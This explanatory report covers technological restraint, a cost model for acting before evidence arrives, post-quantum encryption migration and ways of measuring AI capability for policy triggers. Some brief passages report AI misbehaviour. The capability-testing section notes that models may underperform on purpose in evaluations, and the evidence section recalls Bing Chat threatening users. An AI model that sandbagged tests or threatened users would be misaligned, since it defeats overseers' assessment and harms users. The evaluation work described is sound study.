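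How much useful work early restrictions would have blocked depended almost entirely on what governments chose to restrict. In 2000 the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded, published guidelines against building replicators that could survive in the natural environment. Nobody could build such replicators then, so following the guidelines meant giving up almost nothing. That might have remained true even if the technology had arrived, because Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued in 2004 that molecular factories would not need free-living replicators. But a ban on all nanotechnology could have covered the fatty particles, about a tenth of a micrometre across, that carry the RNA in some Covid vaccines.

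Nobody seems to have quantified any of this. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists nanotechnology only among plausible cases that the group has not investigated. Nanotechnology may not belong on such a list, since people can't really resist building something they don't know how to build. It isn't quite a false alarm either, because governments never acted on the broad warning and the machines may still prove possible.

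The narrow rule should work according to several of the six explanations, because the line is clear, following it means giving up nothing, and no rival is close. It has held for a quarter of a century, but that is almost no evidence of whether it would restrain a laboratory that had a working replicator. The same caution applies to mirror life.

### How rare is restraint?

Some researchers think that famous cases make restraint look rarer than it is. The AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas argues in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that people remember the weapons that appeared and the treaties that failed, but pay little attention to machines that nobody built. By his count, states undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological "death dust" weapons. Maas also thinks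 people wrongly assume that a state dropped a technology only because it would never have worked. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) adds examples of weapons, such as neutron bombs, that states have mostly avoided without any formal agreement.

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, goes further and says it is common to slow a valuable technology out of caution. From the 1970s to the 2000s, for example, American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. She also cites genetic changes to human embryos, which countries have barely pursued even though they never explicitly coordinated. She concludes that economic forces are weaker than people tend to think.

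Korzekwa is less sure. He summarises case studies of geoengineering, nuclear power and trials that deliberately infect volunteers, and finds large benefits that society did not take. But he also gives the main reason for doubt, which is that it is unclear who could have captured those benefits. Faster vaccine trials, for instance, would have saved many lives but might not have earned Pfizer much more money. If companies could not have captured the benefits, these cases show that companies pass up benefits to other people, which is less surprising than passing up their own.

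AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) compares geoengineering's direct costs of $1–10 billion a year with global benefits of roughly $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. It attributes the lack of deployment largely to scientists and activists who block research. But benefits that arrive in the 2050s give governments little incentive to act today. Korzekwa is not surprised that nobody has deployed geoengineering yet, though he thinks this delay cannot explain the lack of research.

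Maas and Grace also count different things. Grace lists technologies that people slowed over safety or ethics. Maas includes delays caused by bureaucratic infighting, fashion and even a mistake, as when English investors avoided mechanised sawmills because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Such accidents are good evidence against the idea that every useful technology is inevitable, but they offer little guidance to anyone trying to restrain a technology on purpose. Some of the examples are also doubtful. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to a taste for touring and a feeling that petrol cars were more masculine, but poor batteries would explain much of it.

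Holding back a technology can do harm, so showing that restraint is possible does not show that it was wise. The strep A rule may have delayed a vaccine for decades. Korzekwa thinks that deliberate-infection trials might have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. AI Impacts' list estimates the lives lost by not running them at between 100,000 and a million. These are all rough guesses.

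### Do the lessons carry over to AI?

People have already tried to repeat Asilomar for AI. The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, held a conference there in 2017 that produced 23 voluntary principles. In March 2023 it called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. No leading developer paused. Blue and Hogan object that the institute copied the weakness of the original conference, which was that the people building a technology set the terms for governing it. They also note that participants at a 2000 reunion of the 1975 conference agreed that commercial interests and polarised opinion had made the original approach unsuitable. The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Grace cites in her Asilomar study, suspects that a small field and milder competition made agreement easier in the 1970s.

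The strongest reason for optimism is that advanced chips offer a possible way to control AI. Hatz describes proposals to govern chips somewhat as treaties govern uranium, because chips are physical objects and few companies can make them. Baker, one of the authors she reviews, thinks this could make checking compliance about as manageable as it has been under nuclear treaties. Others point out that chips give off no radiation for inspectors to detect, and that trained models, unlike uranium, can be copied. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues from the Biological Weapons Convention that an agreement nobody can check may add little security.

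Hatz also argues that a comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. The Soviet Union saw the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy as a way to preserve American dominance, and rejected it. Other countries would probably respond the same way to an AI agreement that froze one country's lead. This fits the wider pattern that restraint fails when someone who can refuse it would lose too much by accepting.

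AI looks unpromising in most of the table's other columns. Maas observes that past restraint was easier when a project took many years, earned nothing along the way and belonged to a single institution. AI has many developers, and they earn money at every stage. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that chemical and biological weapons were easier to give up because they had limited military value, whereas AI is valuable to both armies and companies. Settling either the military or the commercial competition would leave the other in place. The line between dangerous and ordinary work is also unclear. Korzekwa notes that a data centre training a dangerous model may look much like one updating a search engine. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which favours building the ability to halt dangerous AI work worldwide, concedes that such a halt has no perfect historical analogy.

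*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, cites the blinding-laser protocol as a precedent for banning a new technology. The parallel is weak because the protocol required armies to give up little and left development legal, whereas the draft would forbid developing what might be the most valuable technology ever.

The crux is whether superintelligence would be valuable to its makers. Grace (2022) argues that if a superintelligent system would probably destroy whoever built it, it is worthless to them, and they have no deep economic incentive to build it. On that view, superintelligence resembles mirror life more than autonomous weapons. But the argument holds only if governments and companies share the belief and agree on which systems it covers. Biologists who gave up on mirror cells could continue nearly all their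 other work, whereas AI developers would have to stop somewhere on a path where each step so far has benefited them.

Korzekwa also asks how much restraint is enough. Opposition greatly slowed nuclear power in many countries while others kept building, and for someone worried about nuclear waste, half as many plants means about half the problem. If a single AI system could cause a global disaster, the same partial success would not be enough. Grace, however, warns against dismissing imperfect barriers as useless. A delay of a few years could still matter, depending on what safety researchers did with the time.

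## When is it worth acting before the evidence is in?

Acting early is worthwhile when waiting for proof would do more harm, on average, than acting on the occasional false alarm. This depends on how likely and how bad the danger is, and on how much protection people lose by waiting. Waiting can make sense even when the danger is terrible, if a late response would work nearly as well as an early one.

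### A simple model

Suppose a danger is real with probability p and would cause a loss L. A protective measure costs c. It averts a share e₁ of the loss if people adopt it now, and a share e₂ if they adopt it only after proof arrives. For the moment, assume that proof always arrives when the danger is real and never when it isn't.

People who act now pay for the measure either way, and suffer whatever loss it fails to prevent:

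average cost of acting now = c + p(1 − e₁)L

People who wait pay for the measure only if the danger is real, but then suffer more of the loss:

average cost of waiting = p[c + (1 − e₂)L]

Subtracting one from the other shows that acting now is better when

pL(e₁ − e₂) > (1 − p)c

The left side is the extra loss that early action averts, on average. The right side is the average amount wasted on false alarms.

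Take a danger with a 5 per cent chance of being real, a loss of 1,000, a measure that costs 10, and early action that averts 60 per cent of the loss. The answer then turns on what late action can do:

| | Late action averts 20% | Late action averts 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Extra loss averted by acting now | 20 | 5 |
| Waste from false alarms | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Average cost of acting now | 30 | 30 |
| Average cost of waiting | 40.5 | 25.5 |
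| Better choice | Act now | Wait |

The danger is equally likely and bad in both columns, but the better choice changes when late action averts 41 per cent of the loss. If late action worked as well as early action, waiting would be better however large the loss. Acting now can be right even if most warnings turn out to be false alarms, as in Grace's example of twenty warnings.

Nobody needs an exact value of p to use this. Acting now is better whenever p is above c/[c + L(e₁ − e₂)], which is 2.4 per cent in the first column and 9.1 per cent in the second. In the first column, people who disagree about whether the chance is 5 or 50 per cent can still agree that acting now is better.

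Mirror bacteria are the clearest case for early action, because late action might avert almost nothing, while not making them costs very little.

### What the model leaves out

In practice, proof is unreliable. In the second column, where waiting looked better, suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that proof of a real danger comes too late or that nobody believes it. The average cost of waiting then rises from 25.5 to about 33, and acting now becomes the better choice. Even an 18 per cent chance is enough to make acting now better. Governments' disbelief about blinding lasers in 1986 suggests that such failures are common. Proof can also wrongly indicate a danger, so people who wait can suffer false alarms too.

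The measure may have side effects, which count towards c. In the first column, acting now stops being the better choice if they add more than about 11 to c. Side effects are hard to estimate in advance. For example, nobody seems to have expected that American secrecy about fission would alert Soviet scientists. Splitting a measure into stages can help. In 1976 the virologist Albert Sabin came to favour making the swine flu vaccine but holding it in reserve until the virus spread. That would have made late action more effective without vaccinating millions of people against a pandemic that never came.

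The model also assumes that proof arrives by itself, though often somebody has to look for it. Suppose a study could settle at once whether the danger is real, while action would still avert 60 per cent of the loss. The average cost would fall to 20.5, so the study would be worth up to 9.5 in the first column, nearly as much as the measure itself costs, and up to 5 in the second. Some measures prevent people from learning whether the danger is real, as a complete ban on research can.

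Finally, the model becomes unreliable when the imagined loss is enormous. If L is a million instead of a thousand, the threshold for acting in the first column falls to a probability of 0.0025 per cent. Hardly anyone can tell a danger that likely from one a hundred times less likely, so under this model almost any precaution against almost any story about the end of the world would seem worth taking.

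### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is the best-known attempt to turn this kind of reasoning into a rule. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This is consistent with the model, in which a 5 per cent chance can justify acting. But this version of the principle only rules out a bad excuse for delay, and doesn't specify which measures are cost-effective.

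Stronger versions require anyone who wants to do something new to prove first that it is safe, which amounts to ignoring c. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected that such a rule also forbids precautions, because they carry risks too. For example, the American rule that barred human trials of strep A vaccines may have led to many deaths.

Nassim Taleb and colleagues, in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), avoid this problem by reserving the strong rule for risks of "ruin", meaning harms that can spread without limit and nobody can undo. The restriction is sensible because acting late prevents little of such a harm. Applying the rule still requires some evidence that the harm is possible, since otherwise anyone could block anything by imagining a catastrophe.

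### Lead time and Mosca's inequality

The value of acting late depends largely on lead time, the time between deciding to adopt a measure and its taking effect. If a defence takes ten years to build and proof arrives two years before the harm, waiting for proof means finishing the defence eight years after the harm, so its quality hardly matters.

Cryptographers face this question with quantum computers. Most encryption on the internet relies on mathematical problems, such as factoring very large numbers, that ordinary computers cannot solve in any reasonable time. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could solve them, but nobody has built one large enough. *Quantum Horizon* (2026), a study of the threat to Bitcoin and Ethereum, estimates that breaking one common type of encryption would take between 0.5 million and 320 million physical qubits, the basic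 units of a quantum computer. The best machines of 2026 have 1,000 to 1,200, so even the lowest estimate is 400 to 500 times what they have.

The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the problem as an inequality, which Encryption Consulting, a firm that advises on replacing old encryption, gives as

X + Y > Z

Suppose data must stay secret for X years, moving to new encryption takes Y years, and a machine that can break the old encryption is Z years away. If X + Y is greater than Z, there is reason to worry now, because the last message sent under the old encryption, Y years from today, must stay secret for another X years. If the machine arrives before then, anyone who kept a copy can read the message. The NSA (2026), the American agency responsible for protecting national security systems, warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data for this purpose, a strategy known as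 "harvest now, decrypt later".

Current estimates give rough values for Y and Z. The White House's executive order *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (22 June 2026) gives federal agencies until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems agree on secret keys. That makes Y about 4.5 years, if they meet the deadline. For Z, Arqit's *Two Clocks* cites a survey of 26 experts that Mosca and Marco Piani published in March 2026. On average, the experts gave a 28 to 49 per cent chance of a code-breaking quantum computer within ten years, and 51 to 70 per cent within fifteen.

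| Data must stay secret for | X + Y | Chance that the machine comes sooner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5.5 years | Lower than 28–49% |
| 5.5 years | 10 years | 28–49% |
| 10.5 years | 15 years | 51–70% |
| 25 years | 29.5 years | Higher than 51–70% |

A password that changes every year is fairly safe, but a medical record or the name of an intelligence source probably isn't. Before the order, agencies had until 2035, which made Y about 9.5 years. On the same figures, data that must stay secret for 5.5 years then had a 51 to 70 per cent chance of exposure. The new deadline cuts that to 28 to 49 per cent. These estimates apply only to data that someone intercepts, and they assume that the interceptor gets the machine as soon as anyone does. Later action can't protect messages that spies have already copied.

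X matters little for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a program, because nobody can use a future machine to forge a signature today. The migration only has to finish before the machine arrives. The order gives agencies an extra year for signatures, until the end of 2031.

### How the migration is going

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) finalised the main replacement standards in 2024, thirty years after Shor's discovery. These standards, known as post-quantum cryptography (PQC), run on ordinary computers. *PQC Migration Timeline Now Tracks 162 Milestones* (Ivezic, 2026) covers 24 jurisdictions and finds that regulators keep setting earlier deadlines for adopting them. The deadlines still differ by several years: TechRadar's *The quantum countdown* lists 2029 for Google's own systems, 2034 for the G7 and 2035 for Britain's National Cyber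 Security Centre.

Moving a deadline earlier is easier than finishing the work earlier. According to NSA, new commercial equipment for national security systems must be able to support quantum-resistant algorithms from 2027, and by 2030 agencies are to phase out older equipment that cannot. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption* that the agency has warned that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later. Federal buyers also need NIST to validate products, and CyberScoop reporter Johnson describes a backlog there. Published figures can also overstate progress. Arqit, which sells security products, points out that Cloudflare's widely used measure counts only web requests with post-quantum key exchange and does not cover the signatures that protect software updates and hardware.

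A different threat appeared in December 2026, when Anthropic announced that its AI models had found a method that weakens the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the new standards. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the company said the method does not break the standards in practice but left it "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. On 2 December, NSA said that leading AI companies had also disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in current use. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) notes that the agency named neither the systems nor the discoveries. Officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat", and *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (Bloomingbit, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the standard encryption used in online finance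 had not been broken.

In OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*, eight companies, including Amazon, Apple and Google, backed the government and urged organisations to migrate as soon as possible. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, wrote "Yes, we were briefed on something" and "Yes, it's a big deal" in a post quoted in ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026).

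These discoveries change what Z means. It used to be the time until someone built a quantum computer that could break the old encryption, and anyone could follow progress by counting qubits and measuring their errors. A mathematical attack might need no new machine, so it could arrive with much less warning. It might also break the new standards but not the old encryption. That is a weak reason to delay the migration, since a quantum computer would certainly break the old encryption, while the weakness in the new standards is so far theoretical. But it strengthens the case for crypto-agility, which means knowing where a system uses encryption and being able to replace it quickly. Crypto-agility follows Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, and it also shortens Y for the next migration.

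Migrating to post-quantum cryptography is a serious and expensive response to a capability that doesn't exist yet, and hardly anybody calls it premature. It has advantages that AI policy lacks: Shor proved that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break widely used public-key encryption, the protective measure is known, and organisations that adopt it give up money and time but no capability they value.

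### The evidence dilemma over AI

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the problem for AI an "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm.

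In the model's terms, the first worry is that e₁ is small, because nobody yet knows which measures help, and that c is larger than it looks, because a bad rule is hard to remove. The second worry is that e₂ is even smaller than e₁. Both can be true of the same proposal, so repeating either one does not settle whether to act before the evidence is in.

### Evidence first

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024) that governments should depart from existing regulation only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems" (quoted in Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, 2025). Marginal risk is the danger that AI adds to what people could already do. There is a good argument for waiting. Fraud and hacking are already illegal,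 whatever tools the criminal uses. If an AI system gives a would-be poisoner no information that he couldn't find in a library, restricting the system prevents no poisonings, and e₁ is zero.

But Casado also complains that discussion of marginal risk is still largely about "research questions and hypotheticals". The same is true of discussion of any capability that doesn't exist yet. Governments that applied his standard consistently would have left encryption alone until somebody built a quantum computer that could break it.

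Seventeen researchers, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, made a more careful version of the argument in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024). They asked for a "high evidentiary standard" only where policymakers pursue "highly committal policy". The model supports this. If the measure in the first column cost 100 instead of 10, the minimum probability of danger that would justify acting now would rise from 2.4 to 20 per cent. The researchers also wanted a blueprint that matches possible future conditions to policy responses. Casper and colleagues find their milestones "unworkably vague", and say that five of the seventeen researchers had industry affiliations that the article did not disclose. Those affiliations are a good reason to check the argument closely, but they don't refute it.

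Li's position in 2025 was hard to describe as waiting for evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which she co-led at the governor's request, counts predictions, simulations, historical comparisons and adversarial testing as evidence, along with observed harm. It warns that early design choices can lock in later ones, and it recommends rules that would produce more evidence, such as disclosure by developers, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harmful incidents.

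### Resilience instead of prevention

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to putting a number on p at all. In their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024), they call estimates of the probability of disaster from human-level AI "not meaningful", because there is "no past data to calibrate our predictions". They also reject the precautionary principle as a guide to AI policy.

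In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor propose resilience as an alternative, with governments putting most of their effort into helping society withstand harm and much less into keeping dangerous AI from existing or spreading. They expect capable models to spread whatever governments do, and they expect attempts to confine them to a few companies to concentrate power and create single points of failure. They would rather strengthen defences where attacks occur, for instance by finding and fixing software flaws faster.

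This position is attractive under uncertainty because better defences against hackers and epidemics are useful even if AI never makes either of them worse. Part of the cost is therefore not wasted if the alarm is false. Resilience also raises e₂. In the worked example, raising e₂ from 20 to 50 per cent was enough to make waiting the right choice.

Their objection to probabilities is less convincing. Anybody who decides to wait is assuming that p is below the break-even point, even if they never state a number. The objection has force when reasonable estimates fall on both sides of that point, as they do for the worst AI risks, because the result of the calculation then depends on whose estimate is used.

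Resilience takes time to build, as the long replacement of encryption shows, so a policy of resilience partly means acting early. It also does little against a harm that leaves nobody able to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI is unlikely to cause such harms, because they expect the technology to spread through society over decades, leaving time to adapt. Much of their disagreement with those who favour prevention stems from that forecast. The encryption discoveries of December fit both views to some extent. The developers told defenders before any known attack, which is how resilience should work, but the discoveries also put new pressure on the already hurried effort to finish replacing encryption by 2030.

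### Acting early to get the evidence

Casper and colleagues argue that a lack of evidence can itself be a reason to regulate. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. For food, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Ignorance can justify postponing a ban, but it is a poor reason to postpone a label that provides the information people lack.

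Evidence will not simply accumulate while governments wait, partly because companies control much of it. In 2023 users found that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened them, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on its causes. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others, and past success is a weak guide to rare failures. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth, and nine successes are statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as 28 per cent.

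They add that industries have often demanded more proof in order to delay action. They invite readers to guess which of three similar passages comes from congressional testimony on tobacco in 1965, which from a climate sceptic in 1990 and which from a letter on AI regulation in 2024. The resemblance is striking but proves less than they suggest, because similar words can express either an excuse or a fair request. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had already reported that smoking causes lung cancer, so demanding more evidence was unreasonable then in a way it need not be for AI.

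Casper and colleagues propose fifteen measures, nearly all of them meant to produce information. Developers would have to register their most advanced systems, assess the risks, let outsiders assess them too, and report serious incidents. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine measures and the United States had fully adopted one, a government institute for AI safety.

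Casper and colleagues defend such rules against critics who might call them burdensome and say they will lead to harsher ones. They answer that large developers have already promised to do many of these things, and that if a legislature later goes further because of the information, that is evidence-based policy working as intended. But they are too quick to call the downside of registration "practically negligible", since paperwork is a greater burden for a small company than for Google. They also say less about the fact that a process rule is worth having only if somebody can act on what it reveals in time to prevent a loss.

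Even so, their main point holds, and the model helps explain why. A study that settled the question early was worth nearly as much as the protective measure, and most of these rules cost far less than restricting AI would. Casper and colleagues and the California group now largely agree on cheap rules that produce evidence. Expensive restrictions are still in dispute, and it is reasonable to demand stronger evidence for them unless waiting would lose most of the protection.

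If-then commitments are meant to settle that part of the dispute in advance. A developer or government promises to have named protections in place if a system reaches a stated capability. Transformer, an AI policy publication, recommends these commitments to the evidence-first camp on the grounds that no restriction applies until there is evidence for it, so people can agree on the trigger without agreeing on whether anyone will ever reach it. But a trigger must also allow for lead time. Transformer supposes that a legislature might need 24 months to pass a law after a system reaches the trigger. If the harm could follow within a year, governments have to write the law beforehand or set the trigger at an earlier, less dangerous capability.

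## Which signs of a coming AI capability can be measured?

An if-then commitment works only if someone can tell when a system has reached the trigger. Researchers track several signs, including the amount of computing used to train a model and how the model behaves when it detects that people are testing it. The earliest signs tend to be the least reliable, and the more reliable ones mostly appear once the capability has already arrived.

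Different evidence shows that a capability is near, that it is present, or that it will probably do harm. If models complete longer and longer programming tasks, AI that can do AI research unaided is probably getting nearer. If a model carries out such research from start to finish, the capability is present. Harm becomes likely only if the safeguards fail and either someone wants to misuse the model or the model itself tends to act badly. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, treated these questions separately in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

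### Tests of component skills

Most dangerous projects have many steps, and developers can test whether a model can help with each one. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum (an association of AI companies), describes how experts identify a step that stops most people, called a bottleneck, and developers then test whether the model would get a novice past it. For a novice trying to make a biological weapon, the bottleneck might be practical laboratory work.

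Failing such a test is more informative than passing it. If the step really is essential and the model can't help with it, the model can't guide a novice through the whole process. A model that passes may still fail at a step nobody tested. These tests should therefore give many false alarms but miss few real dangers, provided the score reflects the best the model can do.

A test score often doesn't show what a model can do, because the model may refuse to answer, underperform on purpose or run out of computing time. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK AI Security Institute, points out that most tests cap the computing an AI agent can use. When the institute's researchers raised the caps, they found changes in both the scores and how fast the best models appeared to be improving.

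*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, gives the latest results on research skills. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article, describes two tests of judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers have made faster progress in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check each answer and reinforcement learning can reward the correct ones, than in tasks without such a check, such as choosing a good research question.

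If research depends on that kind of judgement, fully automated research is further off than programming scores suggest. But companies can speed up their research without full automation, because their scientists can supply the judgement.

### Uplift trials

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than without it. Researchers measure it by randomly choosing which people get the AI, or which tasks they can use it for, and comparing the results with and without it. This comes closer than a skills test to showing what people could do with the AI.

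*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted laboratory tasks related to making viruses. About half used AI models, and the rest had only the internet. In the AI group 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, against 6.6 per cent in the internet group. This is only mildly reassuring, because only four or five people succeeded in each group. The trial would have needed about 320 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 per cent. Developers had also released much stronger models by the time the results came out.

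In a 2025 trial, METR had 16 experienced programmers complete 246 real tasks and chose at random which ones they could use AI for. They took 19 per cent longer with AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February finds that newer models probably speed programmers up, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much. Some programmers declined to take part, or kept tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to speed up that work, so the results miss some of the work where AI helps most. Many programmers also run several AI agents at once, which makes the time spent on any one task a less useful measure than it was.

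An uplift trial needs people who will work without AI, and among professionals they become harder to find as AI improves.

### Time horizons

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. METR gives each model a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to the results. The chance that the model completes a task that takes people t hours is

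1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50 per cent time horizon and β measures how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. If h is 16 hours and β is 1, the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks of 4 hours. If β is 0.5, it reaches 80 per cent only on tasks of 1 hour.

As METR (2026) explains, a horizon of 16 hours refers to the human labour that a model can replace. People often misread it as the time that the model can work alone, but the model usually finishes much faster.

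METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR estimated only that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours, again with a wide interval.

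By then METR had run out of suitable tasks. It had about 230, none longer than 30 hours (METR, 2026). To find the length at which a model fails half the time, researchers need plenty of tasks that it fails, and the best models were passing too many of the longest ones. The November update adds tasks that would take people far longer, and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, and that horizons on the original plot doubled every four months.

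The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. If horizons double every four months, that factor is equivalent to about five months of progress, and the interval for Opus 4.6 spans nearly fifteen. Time horizons can therefore help to forecast roughly when models will reach a given level, but they are poor evidence that a particular model has just reached it.

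Doublings of the time horizon also don't all represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

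The biggest doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google have published on how their own staff use AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, horizons extrapolated from a capability index were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may come from the extrapolation, because the comparison does not use horizons that METR measured. Even so, a model with a 16-hour horizon may not be able to take over two days of an engineer's ordinary work.

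### Extrapolating a capability index

A capability index combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. An index can add harder benchmarks as models' scores approach the maximum on old ones, so it stays useful for longer than a single test. Forecasters plot the best score over time and extend the line to predict future scores.

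Extending the past trend in AI scores works as a forecast until the pace changes. Epoch AI found that the best score began rising about 90 per cent faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reinforcement learning and to models that reason at length before answering. A forecast based on the earlier trend would have predicted about half the progress that followed.

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the best time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20 per cent chance that it would be below about 15 hours. Her forecast also looked much too low within weeks, when METR published its estimate for Opus 4.6. By the spring, even the lower limit of the estimate for Mythos Preview was 16 hours, above the bottom of her range.

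An index can show that progress is speeding up, but not how close AI systems are to doing research unaided, because nobody knows what score that would require. Outsiders also can't see the scores of every model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a single jump at Mythos Preview followed by a return to the old pace. Including its unreleased models makes a lasting acceleration look more likely.

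### Training compute and pretraining loss

Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model. Developers can estimate it before training starts, so it gives earlier warning than any test. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argued that it was the best available first filter for models that deserve scrutiny, because it rises with capability and outsiders can verify it, but called it an imperfect proxy for risk.

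Training compute has become a worse sign of a model's capabilities since the European Union drafted its AI Act. According to Epoch AI, 90 to 99 per cent of training compute then went into pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. At that time, more compute reliably produced a better model. Developers now gain a lot from later reinforcement learning, from training on text written by other models, and from distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one.

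In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capability. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That count includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A 2023 US order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A regulator who examined only models above that threshold would have missed most of these Claude models.

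A fixed compute limit also weakens every year as algorithms improve. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability halves every six months. After two years, a model just under the limit could do what once took sixteen times as much compute. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so it remains useful for identifying which companies could build an advanced model, although it is a poor guide to what a particular model can do.

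Pretraining loss has a related weakness. It measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining, so lower is better. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that developers agree on common limits based partly on loss, and stop at each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan objects that loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, lists his examples from OpenAI's models:

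| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss, yet o1 scored more than 15 points higher. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4o, o1 and o3, but scored 12 points below o3. Kaplan adds that developers could alter a model's loss by changing how they train or evaluate it. A limit on loss might also push them to use more reinforcement learning, which could be riskier.

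### How much AI speeds up AI research

The most important sign to measure may be how much AI speeds up AI research, because faster research would make other capabilities arrive sooner too. Estimates of this speedup vary widely, largely because people measure different things.

The largest estimates of AI speedup are for individual work. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already found an earlier staff survey uninformative, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. Another reason for doubt is that programmers in METR's own 2025 trial thought AI was helping them when it was slowing them down.

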